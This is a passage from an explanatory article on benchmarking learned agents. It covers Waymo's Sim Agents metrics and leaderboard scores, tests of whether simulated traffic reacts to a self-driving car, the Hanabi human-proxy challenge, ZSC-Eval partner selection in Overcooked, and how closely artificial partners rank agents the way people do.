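| 32 exact copies of the recording | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.354 |

The score in the first row is the fourth root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2. Each bin combines values from all the steps, so a simulator gets credit for a car that waits at a slightly different moment from the real one, but even exact copies can't get a perfect score. Here they score only 0.354. In 2023, copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling for that version.

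Each simulated future has one yes-or-no value for whether a car collides. If a car crashes in 2 of the 32 futures and the real car did not crash, the likelihood of the real outcome is 30/32, or about 0.94.

The overall score is a weighted average of three groups of measures, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, rate of turning and change in that rate.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time until a collision at current speeds.
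- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to its edge and, since 2025, running red lights.

### Scores on the current version

Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compared nine learned simulators under the current rules. The table shows seven of them and a baseline in which each agent keeps a constant speed and direction, taken from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

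| Simulator | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.493 | 0.814 | 0.919 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.492 | 0.815 | 0.918 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.493 | 0.813 | 0.918 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 |

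These figures fit weights of 20 per cent for motion, 45 per cent for interaction and 35 per cent for the map. The seven learned simulators score within 0.006 of one another. AutoWorld's score fell by twice that much, to 0.7746, on a set of scenes with more interaction, so the choice of scenes affects the score more than the choice among these simulators does.

Some developers also train directly to raise their test score. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes further training that uses the challenge's score as the reward. After such training, a high score is weaker evidence for the aspects of realism that the score does not measure.

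### Why a high score does not prove that a model reacts

Each entrant in the challenge supplies both the policy for the simulated drivers and the separate policy that the rules require for the self-driving car. The simulated drivers are therefore never tested with a car that runs someone else's policy. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing entries with driving policies that the entrants do not control.

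If the self-driving car in the recordings always stops at a certain junction, a simulated driver who pulls out without looking will match the recordings as well as one who checks first. The difference between the two drivers shows only when they meet a new car that doesn't stop there.

Revising plans more often should help a model react, but it can lower the model's score. Montali and colleagues tested a prediction model that had not been trained in closed loop. It scored 0.575 when it revised its plans twice a second and 0.338 when it revised them ten times a second.

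Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested reactions directly. In 2,636 recorded scenes, they changed the self-driving car's path so that it turned a different way, shifted sideways or changed speed. They chose paths that put pressure on the surrounding traffic but left it a reasonable way to avoid a crash. The table shows how many surrounding road users per scene, on average, caused a collision with the self-driving car.

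| Surrounding traffic | Model also drives the self-driving car | Self-driving car takes a new path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| CAT-K | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| TrajTok | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| Replayed recordings | Not reported | 0.9829 |

The models do react, since they cause about a seventh as many collisions as replayed traffic. But SMART's collisions rose elevenfold when it no longer controlled the self-driving car. The increase partly reflects the choice of difficult paths, and the self-driving car could not brake to avoid a collision. CAT-K imitated the recordings more closely than SMART but was no better at reacting.

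Even this test doesn't show that the models react as people would. Nobody recorded how people respond to the new paths, so a simulated driver that gave way to everyone could do well.

### Hanabi proxies that nobody can train with

Test partners in Hanabi can respond to what an agent does. In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues provide four human proxies, two for two-player and two for three-player games. The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, whose players use a published set of strategies called the H-Group conventions.

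The researchers released only 3,079 of these games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They keep the proxies on their own server. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games, in which its agent sees only what a player would see. This prevents teams from training an agent with the proxies or repeatedly adjusting it to suit them.

Each proxy began as a behaviour clone with a memory of the game so far. The clones were brittle and scored 0 in about 71 per cent of three-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore trained them further through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the original clone, as in HR-PPO. The share of zero scores fell to 0.3 per cent.

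They then checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people:

- **Predicting moves:** The two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of human moves in games kept out of training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their original clones.
- **Playing with the clones:** The proxies usually scored well with the original clones, which suggests that they had kept the same conventions. Some games failed completely, as the clones' own games often did.
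- **Comparing habits:** When a hint was available, the two-player proxies gave one on 45 and 48 per cent of turns, compared with 47 per cent in the human games. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

Playing with the clones is the most convincing check, because two players could give hints equally often but mean different things by them. But all three checks rely on the same collection of games. None of the released games scored below 13, so they include no team that lost all its lives, and the proxies are probably not very informative about how beginners play. The researchers call testing the proxies with people the ultimate validation, but they had not yet done it.

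### Baseline scores for two and three players

The table gives average scores with the proxies, except in the last row, which shows how the proxies do among themselves.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| FCP | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved through anchored self-play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
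| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not given the conventions | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.8 | 20.9 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each test, so its narrow lead with three players may be due to chance. Newer language models may do much better.

A clone trained on the released two-player games averaged 2.1 points, but an agent trained with such a clone averaged 19.4. When the clone learned from the full dataset instead, the agent averaged 22.6 with two players and 18.8 with three. More data therefore seems to help, although this clone had learned from the same games as the proxies.

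An optional second part of the challenge measures how well agents predict human moves. Agents are scored by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move a person made, so lower is better. With two players, the clone had the best score of the tested agents, at 0.86, and off-belief learning scored 1.33. The best response to a clone had one of the worst scores, 10.82, probably because it gave almost no probability to some of the moves people made. It still played well with the human proxies, whereas the clone was the worst partner.

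### Choosing partners that call for different responses

Researchers who test agents in Overcooked usually choose the test partners themselves, which makes it easy to favour one method by accident. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a standard way to choose these partners.

Researchers first train many candidate partners with private preferences, much as HSP does, but they also give each candidate the ordinary game reward so that it has less reason to sabotage the game. They then train a best response to each candidate and select partners whose best responses differ, because two partners who both keep left in the corridor test the same skill even if one is faster.

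To measure the differences, they count events in each best response's games, such as picking up a plate, and treat the counts as a vector θ. The diversity of a set of partners is

det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

For two vectors of length 1 with dot product s, this equals 1 − s², which is 0 if the best responses have the same pattern of events and 1 if they have no events in common. Wang and colleagues also include earlier, less skilled checkpoints of the chosen partners.

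The agent's score with each partner is divided by the score of that partner's best response. Suppose an agent earns 45 points with a slow partner whose best response earns 60, and 150 with a skilled partner whose best response earns 300. Its results are 0.75 and 0.5, so it came closer to the best response's score with the slow partner. The overall score averages the middle half of the results. This reduces the effect of unusual results but can hide total failure with a few partners, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well.

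In tests, the training methods performed almost equally well on the Overcooked layouts Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, but differed more clearly in kitchens with several recipes. Agents came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts.

Drawing all the partners from one source can also hide weaknesses. In the Lunar Lander study, Simmons and colleagues tested each agent with partners produced in four ways. Among partners with human-like delays, the standard deviation of scores was more than 100 points for every type of agent. Within each of the other three groups, it was only 7 to 29 points, so adding more partners from one of those groups would reveal little.

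### Do artificial partners rank agents as people do?

Wang and colleagues compared rankings of five training methods in two kitchens. The methods were HSP, MEP, FCP, self-play and COLE, which keeps adding partners to its population during training. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In Counter Circuit, for example, people put HSP first and MEP third, while the human proxy reversed them. The other methods kept their places, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

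| Test partners | Agreement with people in Coordination Ring | Agreement with people in Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Self-play came last in every ranking, which raises all these figures. If it is left out, agreement in Counter Circuit is still 1 for ZSC-Eval, but falls to 0.2 for the human proxy and −0.8 for the self-play agents. The sample is small, and a random ranking of five methods would reach an agreement of at least 0.9 about once in 24 tries. ZSC-Eval's partners also resemble the ones HSP trains with, which could favor HSP, although people ranked HSP first in Counter Circuit too.

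Other studies suggest that artificial partners can reveal large differences between agents but are less reliable for comparing good ones. The 2019 clone-trained agent did better than self-play when paired with either the proxy or people, and FCP later did better than its rivals with both kinds of partner. But in Counter Circuit, HSP did better than MEP only when the agents were paired with people. HSP also had a huge lead when paired with a scripted partner that cooked tomatoes, but not when paired with people.

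Cross-play scores can also differ greatly from scores with people. In Hanabi, one self-play agent averaged 21 points with agents from other training runs but only 9 with people. Simmons and colleagues write that researchers rarely check directly whether agents rank the same with people as they do in cross-play.

Trials with people can also give conflicting results. FCP scored higher than a clone-trained agent in two Overcooked studies and lower than one in a third, which used different agents and participants.

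### Frustration and trust

A team's score does not show which partner adapted to the other. In the 2019 study, people improved their teams' scores by keeping out of the way of inflexible agents, which they may have found annoying.

Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of agents generally matched the agents' scores. But in earlier studies, people enjoyed playing with CEC more than with E3T, which scored higher. People in those studies also preferred a clone-trained agent to co-trained agents whose scores were not significantly different from its own.

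Trust is harder to measure in these games because people cannot dismiss their partner. Simmons and colleagues note that when people can take tasks back from an automated system, they often do, either because they doubt its ability or because predicting it takes too much effort. Their Lunar Lander game gives each player separate controls, so neither can take over the other's task. That makes coordination easier to study, but researchers can't tell from a good score whether people would choose to keep using the agent. To find out, they would have to let people take over and count how often they did.
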